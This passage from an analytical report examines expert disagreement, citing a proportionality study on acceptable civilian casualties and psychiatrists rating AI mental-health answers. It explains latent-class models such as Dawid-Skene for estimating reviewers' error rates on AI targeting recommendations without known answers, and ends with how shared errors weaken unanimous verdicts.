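For the headquarters, the middle half of the academics' answers spans a factor of ten, and the middle half of the officers' answers spans a factor of almost seven. For the air base, the factors are about seven and five, so experts disagreed somewhat more about the headquarters, where more was at stake. These figures cover only the participants who named a number, which for the headquarters was 23% of the academics and 42% of the officers. The rest include people who chose an extreme answer, so disagreement among all the participants may have been wider.

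Within the expert groups, Statman and colleagues found that nationality made a difference, but academic field and officers' combat experience made no real difference. For the headquarters, the gap between the lower and upper quartiles was 950 deaths among American officers and 83 among Israeli officers. It was 935 among American academics and 115 among other academics.

The researchers attribute the difference in spread to Americans naming higher numbers, because people distinguish less finely between large quantities. This can explain only part of the difference. If spread grew in proportion to the numbers, the quartile gap divided by the median would be similar for every group, but for the headquarters it was 5.43 among American officers and 1.15 among non-American academics.

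An officer's army mattered more than which of the two targets was under attack, according to a regression in the report's appendix. The regression estimates the rate at which people set their limit at a given number of deaths, among those who have not already set a lower one. The rate for American officers was 24% of the rate for Israeli officers, so the Americans tended to set much higher limits. Officers' rate for the headquarters was 65% of their rate for the air base, so they tended to set higher limits for the headquarters.

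The study's other two criteria were sensitivity to relevant facts and resistance to bias. Experts did well on sensitivity. Academics and officers on average accepted more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base, while laypeople showed no clear difference. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon, 2016) had earlier found, in an experiment on targeted killings, that the proportionality judgments of 331 legal experts also responded to relevant facts.

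The bias results are harder to interpret. The researchers varied the order of the targets, whether the attack was in the past or the future, and whether participants read that about 30 civilians would die. They describe academics as about as biased as laypeople, but the strongest effects in the appendix are statistically significant only at the 10% level, not the usual 5%. They found no bias among officers, but could easily have missed one, because the 95% interval for the officers' estimated response to the figure of 30 runs from about half the normal rate to 1.8 times that rate. A casualty estimate displayed by a targeting system could therefore still influence the officers who read it.

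These results show that experts disagree, and the national gap is clearly systematic. But participants judged each target only once, so the results do not show whether each expert holds a stable standard. An officer who answered 50 might have answered 200 a week later. Few people have ever had to give such a number, and some of the variation is probably guesswork.

### Replies from lawyers and philosophers

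Two legal scholars replied in the same Hebrew volume. Amichai Cohen argued that the treaty's drafters deliberately left "excessive" vague. He said the rule protects civilians mainly by requiring commanders to gather intelligence, plan to reduce harm, warn civilians where possible, leave the decision to whoever knows most about the likely effects, and investigate afterwards. Cohen noted that the few international convictions for disproportionate attacks all involved missing precautions, not excessive harm alone.

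This is a good reason to inspect procedures, since an inspector can check whether a commander requested fresh imagery. But a limit is still necessary, because two commanders could take every precaution, arrive at the same estimate of 100 deaths, and still disagree about whether to attack.

Mordechai Kremnitzer attributed the spread to the vagueness of the rule, conflicting moral intuitions and different estimates of the military advantage. Suppose a person's limit equals the military value of the target multiplied by a moral weight, the number of deaths that person would accept per unit of value. If estimates of value and moral weights each differ by a factor of three, limits can differ by a factor of nine. In the scenarios, nobody could predict the strike's exact effect on the war, so participants had to guess the target's value. Sulitzeanu-Kenan emphasised the moral weight in the Israel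 Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*: "Nobody can actually say what this number should be". The experiment cannot show which factor contributed more. Kremnitzer suggested that commanders should try to estimate how many lives a strike would save. A follow-up could give participants that number and measure how far the spread narrows.

Kremnitzer also proposed mock trials to supply worked examples where case law is missing, and asked commanders to consider what losses among their own civilians they would accept from a comparable enemy strike. Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan answered that proportionality still rules out clearly excessive attacks. They suggested that a state that faces no threat to its existence might refrain from attacking in doubtful cases, though restraint can leave its own civilians exposed. They also thought that courts could rarely justify convicting a soldier for breaking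 the rule.

A later philosophical article, *In Bello Proportionality* (2022), is harsher about expertise, arguing that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance. It recommends viewing proportionality through virtue ethics, which focuses on the decision-maker's character. That may be useful for educating officers, but it is less useful for auditing them because a sign-off log records only their verdicts.

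### Three psychiatrists and a negative alpha

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) examined how experts disagree when they all judge the same cases. After a 90-minute calibration session, three psychiatrists each scored the same 360 AI answers to invented messages about mental health problems, rating eight factors on five-point scales. The pooled intraclass correlation was 0.269, meaning that only about 27% of the variation in scores reflected differences between the answers.

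Raters agreed least on "boundaries", which covered how clearly an answer stated the limits of an AI. Its intraclass correlation was 0.087 and its Krippendorff's alpha was −0.203. Jafari and colleagues concluded that when one rater scored high, others systematically scored low. The raters may have ranked the answers in opposite orders, or some may have scored nearly every answer lower than others did.

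Alpha can be negative even when raters don't rank the answers in opposite orders. Suppose three raters ignore the answers and always give 4, 3 and 2 respectively, so none of them ranks any answer above another. The squared differences within each case are 1, 1 and 4, which average 2. Two scores drawn at random from the whole study often come from the same rater and match, so the average squared difference is only 4/3. Alpha is then 1 − 2/(4/3) = −0.5.

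The published figures point the same way. Let *c* be the share of variance due to cases and *r* the share due to constant differences between raters. If the scores count as evenly spaced numbers, alpha for three raters and many cases is approximately

(3*c* − *r*) / (3 − *r*).

Alpha is negative whenever *r* is more than three times *c*. With *c* = 0.087 and alpha = −0.203, *r* is about 0.72. Roughly 70% of the variation on boundaries was therefore a constant gap between psychiatrists, 9% reflected the answers, and the remaining 20% or so was reviewer-by-case differences and noise. The split is approximate because Jafari and colleagues chose alpha because it suits ranked categories, and it may weight the steps between them differently. But the intraclass correlation is above zero, and opposite rankings would have pushed it below zero, so the psychiatrists' scores tended slightly to rise and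 fall together.

Jafari and colleagues also report that when Rater A gave a 4 for boundaries, Rater C gave a 2 in 96% of cases. But Rater C gave a 2 to 92% of all the answers, and to 89% of those that Rater A did not score as 4. The average gap between the two was 1.69 points. Their disagreement was systematic, as Jafari and colleagues say, but it mainly reflected different overall scoring levels rather than opposite judgments of the answers. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) recommends separating how people use a scale from whether their scores respond to the severity of a case. By that test, Rater C's boundary scores are of little use for telling which answers were better.

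In interviews, Expert C reported giving high marks only when an answer reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Expert A accepted an answer that suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues argue that more calibration would not settle this disagreement, because one expert would have to give up a defensible clinical philosophy. Their argument is convincing about whether a reminder is necessary. But raters can tell whether an answer contains one by reading it, so a form that asked the two questions separately would probably produce high agreement on whether the reminder is present.

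Each of the three psychiatrists scored 360 answers, which is enough to show that they differed from one another. But each outlook had only one representative and could be that person's habit, so three raters are too few to show that psychiatrists fall into three schools. The narrow confidence interval around the alpha, from −0.244 to −0.160, does not remove this uncertainty. Each psychiatrist also scored each answer only once, so the study cannot separate reviewer-by-case differences from noise.

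An inconsistency in how the paper describes the scoring scale also weakens the claim that Expert C was consistently strict. The paper first describes 5 as the best score on every factor, but later interprets C's high harm scores as meaning more harm. If the first description is right, C considered the answers safer than the other raters did.

The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers on hallucinations and suicide. Scores for suicide answers differed from their average by 0.598 points, compared with 0.461 for answers about ADHD, a statistically significant gap. But ten categories allow 45 such comparisons, and disagreement was also slightly higher for mild cases than for moderate ones, so the evidence that experts disagree most on grave cases is only suggestive.

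### Questions of fact and questions of standard

Whether the lorry carries a rocket launcher is a question of fact that a search could settle. If it carries water pipes, a recommendation that labels them a launcher is wrong whatever the analysts think.

No search could show that 50 civilian deaths are excessive, because that judgment requires weighing the deaths against the military gain. Part of the judgment is factual, such as how many people are nearby and whether the strike would disable the headquarters. Janina Dill, writing on the legal site Just Security, argued that how to weigh human life against military gain is not a technical military question, and noted that in some armed forces civilian leaders decide it.

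Some cases are clear enough to treat almost as facts. Military manuals give the example of bombing a lone fuel tanker in the middle of a crowded city. A Chatham House report discussed in Just Security called this evidently excessive. In less clear cases, lawyers still dispute the terms of the proportionality rule. Opinio Juris' *What We Are Really Arguing About* (2026) replies to Luigi Daniele, who holds that civilian harm counts as "incidental" only if it is the lesser, side consequence of an attack. It rejects this view as contrary to the law and to state practice. A strike that mostly kills civilians would fail Daniele's test before anyone weighed its military advantage.

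Calling a strike recommendation "wrong" has a definite meaning only relative to a stated standard. Suppose a reviewer sees 100 proposed strikes, of which 10 are clearly excessive, 60 are clearly acceptable and 30 are disputed. The reviewer rejects all 10 clearly excessive strikes and 15 of the disputed ones.

| Standard for the 30 disputed strikes | Wrong recommendations | Detection rate | False-rejection rate |
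|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All are excessive | 40 | 25/40 = 62.5% | 0/60 = 0% |
| All are acceptable | 10 | 10/10 = 100% | 15/90 = 17% |

The verdicts are the same in both rows. A force that publishes a detection rate for such decisions has to say whose standard it used. Mishra and colleagues face the same choice with safety ratings, where the reference can come from trained raters who apply written guidelines or from the judgment of a diverse crowd. For military review, a written rule can turn part of the problem into a factual one. If orders forbid any strike expected to kill more than five civilians without a general's approval, an inspector can check whether a reviewer passed an entry with an estimate of eight, although this doesn't settle whether five is the right limit.

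Disagreement over facts is a fault in oversight, or at least evidence of one, and better imagery or training may reduce it. Careful people with the same information can also disagree over a contested standard. This is a reason to involve several reviewers, because with only one, nobody would see that colleagues would have decided differently. Jafari and colleagues recommend treating such disagreement as a signal to escalate a case or act more cautiously, which would suit target review when there is time.

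However, the outcome should not depend on who happens to be on duty. Suppose a strike on the headquarters is expected to kill 100 civilians. The quartiles in the proportionality study imply that between 25% and 50% of the officers who named a number would allow it, so two of them picked at random would disagree 38% to 50% of the time. If three such officers review the strike and any one can block it, it goes ahead at most 12.5% of the time. Under majority rule, it could go ahead up to 50% of the time. Even with more reviewers, someone with authority must still choose a standard and a rule for combining verdicts, and be accountable for both.

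## Latent-class models of reviewers and recommendations

Latent-class models explain a set of verdicts by a small number of hidden groups. Some sort recommendations into correct and wrong ones, and estimate each reviewer's error rates even though nobody knows which recommendations are which. Others sort reviewers into groups that apply different standards. The algebra is nearly the same, but a military force that confuses the two uses can mistake a reviewer's different standard for incompetence.

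### Error rates without known answers

Suppose three analysts each reject 11.5% of the same 1,000 recommendations. If they rejected at random, all three would reject the same recommendation only once or twice. If they all reject the same 34, those recommendations probably share something that reviewers object to. A latent-class model assumes that the shared feature is being wrong, and uses the overlap to estimate how often each analyst notices a wrong recommendation.

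Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed this method for medical records, where the patient's true condition is often unavailable. Let *p* again be the share of recommendations that are wrong, and let each reviewer have their own detection rate *D* and false-rejection rate *F*. Suppose reviewers 1 and 2 reject the lorry entry and reviewer 3 approves it. The chance of those verdicts is *D*₁*D*₂(1 − *D*₃) if the entry is wrong and *F*₁*F*₂(1 − *F*₃) if it is correct. Since nobody knows which it is, the model weights the two by how common they are:

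*p* *D*₁*D*₂(1 − *D*₃) + (1 − *p*) *F*₁*F*₂(1 − *F*₃).

The likelihood multiplies one such term for every recommendation *i*:

*L* = ∏ᵢ [ *p* ∏ⱼ *d*ᵢⱼ + (1 − *p*) ∏ⱼ *f*ᵢⱼ ].

Here *d*ᵢⱼ is reviewer *j*'s detection rate if they rejected recommendation *i*, and one minus that rate if they approved it. *f*ᵢⱼ is the corresponding value for the false-rejection rate. The estimates are the values of *p* and the reviewers' rates that maximize *L*.

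Multiplying the rates is legitimate only under conditional independence, meaning that once the true state of a recommendation is known, one reviewer's verdict does not help predict another's. That assumption rarely holds in clinical practice, according to *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy* (Cerullo, Pinkney and colleagues, 2025). *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues, 2015) points out another simplification, the assumption that a reviewer is equally likely to err on every case, however obvious or subtle.

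Once the rates are known, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a particular recommendation is wrong. Suppose 10% of recommendations are wrong and each of three reviewers has a detection rate of 0.7 and a false-rejection rate of 0.05. If the first two reviewers reject a recommendation and the third approves it, the probability that the recommendation is wrong and receives these verdicts is 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.0147. The probability that it is correct and receives the same verdicts is 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0021. Given these verdicts, the probability that the recommendation is wrong is 0.0147/(0.0147 + 0.0021), or 0.87.

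| Reviewers who reject | Term if wrong | Term if correct | Probability that the entry is wrong |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 0.0343 | 0.0001 | 0.997 |
| 2 | 0.0147 | 0.0021 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0.0063 | 0.0406 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 0.0027 | 0.7716 | 0.003 |

A single rejection raises the probability that a recommendation is wrong only from 10% to 13%, because the two approvals are evidence that it is correct. In 1,000 recommendations, about 141 would draw exactly one rejection, and 19 of those would be wrong. A commander might still refuse to strike when the chance of error is 13%.

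### The expectation-maximisation steps

In practice the rates are unknown too. Expectation-maximisation (EM), the procedure that Dawid and Skene used, estimates the rates and the probabilities in turn:

1. Make a rough first guess at which recommendations are wrong, for example those that most reviewers rejected.
2. Calculate the share of wrong recommendations and each reviewer's two rates as if that guess were true (maximisation).
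3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each recommendation is wrong, as in the table above (expectation).
4. Return to step 2, but count each recommendation fractionally. An entry with a probability of 0.87 counts as 0.87 of a wrong recommendation and 0.13 of a correct one. Stop when the figures no longer change.

With the three reviewers above, 1,000 recommendations would produce about 774 entries with no rejections, 141 with one, 51 with two and 34 with three. Starting from the majority verdict, the procedure gives these estimates:

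| | Share wrong | Detection rate | False-rejection rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Majority verdict taken as true | 8.5% | 80% | 5.1% |
| After one more round | 8.5% | 76% | 5.5% |
| After two more rounds | 8.7% | 75% | 5.4% |
| Final estimate | 10% | 70% | 5% |

Scoring reviewers against the majority overstates their accuracy, because each reviewer's own vote counts toward the majority. It also leaves out the roughly 22 wrong recommendations that the majority approved. Fractional counting gradually adds these back.

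*Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) reports the same result with real data. Three experienced readers independently examined the chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills for thickening of the lung lining. Judged against the majority, the readers missed 15%, 25% and 16% of cases. The latent-class estimates were 24%, 36% and 25%.

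Those estimates were also imprecise. The readers' false-positive rates, between 1% and 3.5%, had standard errors of half a percentage point or less. The standard errors for the miss rates were 11 to 17 points, so a rough 95% interval for the second reader's detection rate runs from 31% to 98%. Only about 5.4% of the men (91) had the condition, so there were few cases from which to estimate how often readers missed it. A force whose software is usually right would likewise have few software errors from which to estimate its reviewers' detection rate, the figure it most needs.

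Dawid and Skene called EM a "slow but sure way" of reaching the best estimates, but it can fail from a poor starting point. If every recommendation begins with the same probability of being wrong, step 2 gives each reviewer a detection rate equal to that reviewer's false-rejection rate. Step 3 then leaves the probabilities unchanged, so repeating the steps has no effect. Analysts therefore usually run EM from several starting points and keep the solution with the highest likelihood.

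### Why two reviewers are too few

With *R* reviewers, the model has 2*R* + 1 unknowns: two rates for each reviewer and the share of recommendations that are wrong. The data are counts of verdict patterns. Three reviewers can produce eight patterns, from three approvals to three rejections. Only seven of those counts are free to vary, because all eight must sum to the number of recommendations. In general, *R* reviewers give 2^*R* − 1 free counts, or degrees of freedom.

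| Reviewers | Unknowns | Free counts | Free counts left over |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | −2 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| 5 | 11 | 31 | 20 |

This shortfall is why the two reviewers who agreed on 94% of entries could have had very different detection rates.

Researchers with only two reviewers sometimes assume that one of them is always right. Walter and Irwig mention the temptation to treat a senior clinician this way. Suppose an analyst and a senior officer both have detection rates of 70% and false-rejection rates of 5%, and 10% of recommendations are wrong. If the force treats the senior officer's verdicts as the truth, it will count the analyst as wrong whenever the officer makes a mistake and the analyst doesn't. The analyst will then seem to catch only 45% of wrong recommendations and to reject 7% of correct ones.

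Three reviewers are just enough to estimate the model but not to test it, because with seven unknowns and seven free counts it can usually reproduce the data exactly whether or not its assumptions hold. Four reviewers leave six degrees of freedom, so an analyst can compare the predicted pattern counts with the observed ones and reject the model if they differ too much. Walter and Irwig recommend three to five reviewers as a compromise between information and computing effort, which mattered more in 1988. They also warn that the test may have low power to detect a bad model. Even a good fit does not prove the model correct. Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016) note in *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* that models with different assumptions about shared errors can fit equally well and give different error rates.

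An ordinary sign-off chain supplies too few counts to fit the model, even with three people. The legal adviser sees only the entries that the analyst approved, and the commander sees only those that both approved. Each entry is either rejected by one of the three or approved by all of them, so there are four possible outcomes. That gives three free counts for seven unknowns. Walter and Irwig describe the same shortage in sequences of medical tests, where each new test adds two unknowns but only one free count. To use the model, a force would have to send a sample of entries to all three people regardless of what the others decided.

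### Two reviewers in two sectors

Two reviewers can be enough to estimate the reviewers' error rates if they work on two sets of recommendations with different shares of errors. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed this for two medical tests in two populations. Each population provides three free counts, six in all. If each test has the same error rates in both populations, there are also six unknowns: four error rates and two disease rates.

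The algebra is short when both reviewers have the same rates. Let *q* be the share of recommendations that each reviewer rejects and *b* the share that both reject. In every sector,

*b* = *q*(*D* + *F*) − *DF*.

Suppose 5% of recommendations are wrong in a rural sector and 20% in a city, and the reviewers have their usual rates of 0.7 and 0.05. In the rural sector *q* is 0.0825 and *b* is 0.0269. In the city they are 0.18 and 0.10. An analyst who knows only these four figures can subtract one equation from the other:

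*D* + *F* = (0.10 − 0.0269)/(0.18 − 0.0825) = 0.75.

Putting 0.75 back into either equation gives *DF* = 0.035. The two numbers that add to 0.75 and multiply to 0.035 are 0.70 and 0.05, the reviewers' true rates.

The algebra does not determine which number is the detection rate. The figures fit equally well if 95% of rural recommendations and 80% of city ones are wrong, and the reviewers reject only 5% of wrong recommendations and 70% of correct ones. This mirror-image solution exists for any number of reviewers. Analysts exclude it by assuming that reviewers reject wrong recommendations more often than correct ones. This is reasonable for trained staff, but analysts cannot confirm it from the verdicts alone.

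Hui and Walter tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis. They used results from 555 people in a school-district study, where they estimated that 2.7% had the disease, and 1,322 people in a sanatorium study, where the estimate was 72%. They estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3%. This is encouraging, although the confirmed patients came from the same sanatorium study and could not be used to check false positives.

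Error rates may differ between military sectors, which would violate the model's requirement that they be constant. Wrong recommendations may be harder to recognise in a city than on an open road. If reviewers detected 70% of wrong recommendations in the rural sector but only 50% in the city, the same calculation would give a detection rate of 41% for both, which is lower than either true rate. It would also estimate that 15% and 30% of recommendations were wrong, when the true shares were 5% and 20%. Because the model estimates six parameters from six free counts, it would still fit the data perfectly, so the fit would not reveal these errors.

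### False certainty and a contested diagnosis

Small samples cause a different kind of error. Dawid and Skene illustrated their method with five anaesthetists who graded 45 patients' fitness for surgery from 1 to 4. One of them graded each patient three times, so there were seven gradings per patient. With four possible grades, the model has 63 unknowns to estimate from only 315 gradings.

Most of the resulting probabilities were 0 or 1. Zhao, Boyett and colleagues (2011), in *Maximum likelihood estimation of reviewers' acumen in central review setting*, found this implausible given how often the anaesthetists disagreed. Patient 36 received four gradings of 3 and three of 4, yet the model assigned a probability of 1 to a true grade of 4. The anaesthetists all agreed on grade 4 for only one patient, so the data provided little information about how any of them graded patients whose true grade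 was 4.

Zhao and colleagues blamed redundant parameters, and their altered method gave patient 36 a 73% chance of grade 3. Their diagnosis is doubtful, because Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models of Repeated Categorical Ratings*, kept the original parameters and got a similar figure, 78%. They added only a weak initial assumption that reviewers are fairly accurate, worth about eight earlier cases per grade. Their result suggests that the false certainty came from scarce data. A military force that fits the model to a few dozen target entries should likewise distrust any probability close to 0 or 1.

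Zhao and colleagues also applied their version to five neuropathologists who classified brain tumours from 172 patients. The estimates suggest that one reviewer recognised every anaplastic astrocytoma, a fast-growing tumour, but gave the same label to 42% of glioblastomas, which are more malignant. Zhao and colleagues conclude that this reviewer "clearly needs some improvement". The reviewer may have made errors, or may have used a different boundary between the two tumours. The model cannot distinguish these explanations, because its "true" diagnosis is the one that best accounts for all five reviewers' labels.

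### Forty officers with two casualty thresholds

The difficulty is worse when officers disagree about the standard. Suppose 40 officers judge the same 100 proposed strikes, and each strike comes with an estimate of civilian deaths. Twenty-five officers reject any strike expected to kill more than 20 civilians, and the other 15 reject only those expected to kill more than 60. Forty of the strikes have estimates of 20 deaths or fewer, 20 have estimates between the two thresholds, and 40 have estimates above 60.

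All 40 officers agree on the 80 strikes outside the disputed range. On the 20 inside it, the 25 stricter officers agree with one another, as do the 15 more permissive ones. These groups contain 300 and 105 pairs, so 405 of the 780 possible pairs agree, or 52%. The other 375 pairs, each made up of one stricter and one more permissive officer, disagree. Average agreement across all 100 strikes is about 90%, which doesn't show that the officers split into two groups on the disputed strikes.

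A latent-class model that sorts recommendations only into wrong and correct would misrepresent these officers. Its best fit places the 20 disputed strikes with the 40 that everybody rejects. The 25 stricter officers then seem to detect every wrong recommendation, and the other 15 seem to miss a third of them. If the group sizes were reversed but the standards stayed the same, the best fit would place the disputed strikes with the correct recommendations, and the stricter officers would seem to reject a third of those.

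The alternative is to let the hidden classes be groups of officers. Each class *g* contains a share *w* of the officers and has its own probability of rejecting each strike. The chance of one officer's full set of answers is

∑ *w* × (product over strikes of the class's probability of giving that answer),

where the sum runs over the classes. The likelihood multiplies this figure across officers, and EM estimates the shares and probabilities as before. The roles of the two sides have changed: officers now belong to hidden classes, and the strikes are the questions that separate them.

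Only the disputed strikes help to classify officers. Suppose officers depart from their own group's threshold in 10% of cases. The prior chance that a given officer belongs to the stricter group is 25/40, or 62.5%. Rejecting one disputed strike raises that chance to 94%, and rejecting four out of five raises it above 99.9%. A hundred strikes on which both groups agree would leave it at 62.5%. An exercise made up of easy cases would therefore show a single group of officers, however deeply they disagreed about hard ones.

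### How many classes

Pullin and colleagues explain that when the classes are states of a recommendation, the analyst fixes their number in advance to match the possible verdicts. When the classes are groups of reviewers, nobody knows the number beforehand, so analysts fit models with one class, then two, then three, and compare them.

Adding a class almost never makes the fit worse, so the comparison has to penalise complexity. The most common measure is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

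BIC = −2 ln *L* + (number of parameters) × ln(number of officers).

The model with the lowest value is preferable. If the 40 officers judge five disputed strikes and always follow their own thresholds, the results are:

| Classes | Parameters | −2 ln *L* | Penalty | BIC |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5 | 264.6 | 18.4 | 283.1 |
| 2 | 11 | 52.9 | 40.6 | 93.5 |
| 3 | 17 | 52.9 | 62.7 | 115.6 |

A second class improves the fit enormously. A third adds six parameters and no improvement, so BIC selects two.

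Real answers are less tidy, and different measures often point to different numbers of classes. *A systematic review of latent class analysis in psychology* (Sorgente, Caliciuri and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Akaike information criterion, which has a lighter penalty, tends to give too many classes. BIC tends to give too few when the sample is below 300. In the bootstrapped likelihood ratio test, a computer generates many artificial data sets from the model with fewer classes, fits that model and one with an extra class to each, and records how much the extra class improves the fit by chance. The analyst keeps the extra class if it improves the fit to the real data by far more than that.

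These measures usually narrow the choice to two or three candidates. The guidelines that Sorgente and colleagues collected then recommend checking whether the classes make sense in theory, whether any is too small to trust, and how clearly the model assigns each person to one class. They also recommend many random starting points, at least 50 to 100 by one account, because EM can converge to a poor solution.

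Published analyses often fall short of this. Sorgente and colleagues examined 313 analyses from psychology papers published between 2013 and 2023 and found that 84% did not report their starting values. Among those that stated how many models they compared, about 40% did not include a one-class model, so they did not test whether separate groups existed.

### How many officers

Published guides recommend a sample of at least 300, more than 400 or at least 500 people, depending on the guide. In the analyses that Sorgente and colleagues reviewed, the median sample size was 1,234 and the smallest was 40. Several guides also advise against classes with fewer than 50 members, or less than 5% of the sample. The example's panel of 40 officers is smaller than the 50-member minimum for a single class.

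Other guidance is more lenient. *Profiles of teacher–child interaction quality in groups of 3-year-old children* cites a suggestion that 30 people may be enough if the classes are very distinct. It also cites a rule that *k* questions need at least 2^*k* people. By that rule, 40 officers would be enough for five questions (2⁵ = 32), but ten questions would require 1,024 officers.

Much of the difference between these rules comes from how consistent people are. In the BIC example, 40 officers were plenty because nobody departed from their threshold. If officers departed from it in 30% of cases, the second class would still add about 22 points to the penalty, but the improvement in fit would usually be smaller than that, so BIC would usually select one class despite the real division. With 400 equally inconsistent officers, the improvement would be about twice the penalty, and BIC would normally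 select two classes.

A force cannot easily assemble 400 target analysts, but it can choose better questions. Sorgente and colleagues note that questions that separate the classes well reduce the harm from a small sample. For the officers, this means including more strikes in the range where people disagree, and perhaps running a small pilot study to find that range.

### Classes are not types of people

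Latent-class analysis can also find groups where there are none. Suppose 40 officers judge strikes expected to kill 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 civilians, and their limits on acceptable deaths are spread evenly, with no gap between a strict camp and a permissive one. Seven officers reject none of the strikes, seven reject only the worst, six reject the worst two, six reject the worst three, seven reject the worst four and seven reject all five. BIC, for which lower is better, is about 252 for one class and no higher than 197 for two, so it still clearly favours two.

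A latent-class model treats an officer's answers as unrelated once it has accounted for the officer's class. Within a single class, knowing that an officer rejected the 20-death strike would not help predict their answer on the 100-death one. But anyone who rejects the milder strike also rejects the worse one, and the model can reproduce that link only by adding classes, which divides a continuous range into pieces and reports each piece as a group.

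Some methodologists call this the "salsa effect", after jars of mild, medium and hot salsa that differ only in strength. None of the 313 analyses that Sorgente and colleagues reviewed mentioned it. Plotting each class's rejection rates by type of recommendation can help to reveal it. If one class rejects more of every type, the lines are roughly parallel and the classes may be levels on one scale. If one class objects to weak identifications and another to strikes near homes, the lines cross, which is better evidence that the classes apply different standards.

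By that test, even the officers with thresholds of 20 and 60 differ only in severity. They form two groups because nobody's threshold lies in between, and a histogram of the thresholds would show this more directly than a latent-class model. The model is more useful when people disagree on several dimensions.

Evidence other than the reviewers' verdicts can support a latent class. In *Mind the gap*, a study of how doctors grade patients' fitness for surgery, surgeons put 69% of patients in the two lowest risk categories, while anaesthesiologists put 47% there. If a model separated the two professions without being given the doctors' job titles, its classes would correspond to a real difference between the doctors. A military study could check whether its classes match the officers' army, branch or legal training. It could start with nationality, because American and Israeli officers differed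 in the proportionality experiment.

A match of that kind would still not show that each officer has a fixed standard. The model gives each person a probability of belonging to each class, such as 82% for one class and 10% and 8% for two others. Researchers could learn more by repeating the exercise with the same people some months later, and with a new group. Sorgente and colleagues reject the idea that a population has one true number of classes, and treat every solution as an approximation that may be useful. A military force might find a solution useful if it identifies which kinds of strike need a clearer rule.

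### No published study of military reviewers

Nobody appears to have published a latent-class analysis of how military personnel review AI output. The military experiments measure average responses, and their designs are not well suited to finding hidden groups. In Lushenko's war-college survey, for instance, few officers would have rated the same randomly generated system. A moderate average could come from combining one group that trusts most systems with another that trusts hardly any.

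The closest recent application of latent-class models to judgments of AI output uses AI models as the reviewers. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025), seven language models judged whether 250 answers to reasoning questions agreed with a reference answer. Each model judged every answer ten times under each of three sets of instructions, for 52,500 verdicts in total. Human labels were available, so the researchers could check the latent-class estimates against known answers.

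The standard latent-class model gave 95% intervals for the share of wrong answers that a reviewer accepted. These intervals missed the true share in all 42 combinations of AI reviewer, instructions and question set, because an AI reviewer's repeated verdicts on the same answer were not independent. Different people would probably repeat one another's mistakes less than a single AI reviewer repeats its own, so the result may overstate the problem for a panel of officers. Zhang and Martinez proposed a version that also estimates the correlation between verdicts, but it generally needs five verdicts per case instead of three.

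They also found that the model recovered the true state of individual answers best when reviewers treated right and wrong answers very differently. For military reviewers, this difference is the gap between the detection rate and the false-rejection rate. Verdicts show a clear pattern when reviewers reject 70% of wrong recommendations and 5% of correct ones, but almost none when they reject 12% and 8%, so the method is weakest for the panels that most need checking.

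Existing military data might support a first test. If enough cadets in the West Point experiment by Kahn and colleagues saw the same aircraft images, an analyst could estimate each cadet's error rates from the answers they gave before seeing any advice, without using the aircraft's true identities, and then compare the estimates with the actual error rates.

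## Shared errors and tests with known answers

Suppose three analysts approve the lorry entry, and the lorry turns out to be carrying water pipes. All three saw the label "rocket launcher" before they watched the same few seconds of video, in which a tarpaulin hid the pipes. They had learned on the same course that launchers in this area travel under tarpaulins, and they worked under the same doctrine of treating a vehicle near an enemy phone as military. The second and third approvals add little to the first, because whatever misled one analyst probably misled the others.

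These causes need different remedies. Hiding the label would help with the first, and video from another angle would help with the second. Analysts from another unit might have had different training. Doctrine is harder to deal with, because everyone in the force follows it.

Nobody appears to have measured shared error among military reviewers, but other fields give reason to expect it. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) notes that AI output measurably changes what people produce when they label data or write code, and warns that it could also make peer reviewers' opinions converge. In the fetal ultrasound study described earlier, readers often repeated the AI's mistakes. Subtil and colleagues explain that medical tests may be wrong on the same cases because they rely on a similar biological principle, or because they all detect severe cases more easily than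 mild ones.

A wrong recommendation with few visible clues is the military counterpart of a mild case. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of the easy errors and 50% of the hard ones, and the two kinds are equally common. Each reviewer then misses 30% of errors overall. Two reviewers who never influence each other would both miss 1% of the easy errors and 25% of the hard ones, which is 13% of all errors. If their misses were unrelated, they would both miss only 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%.

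Differences between reviewers can also help the force. Subtil and colleagues point out that tests that detect different groups of patients may also miss different groups. Similarly, an imagery specialist and a communications specialist could each catch errors that the other misses.

A unanimous verdict is much less reassuring when panel members tend to make the same errors. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) reports simulations of 14-member panels whose members are each right 70% of the time. If the members were independent, all 14 would be wrong on about one question in 20 million. This rises to about one in 2,000 with a correlation of 0.2 between members, and to about one in 66 with a correlation of 0.5.

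A single analyst can make a similar mistake by counting the software's label and their own impression of a video as two separate pieces of evidence, although both come from the same video. In the theoretical model from *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), people who overlook this kind of overlap can make worse decisions with AI help than without it.

### Errors that look sound to every reviewer

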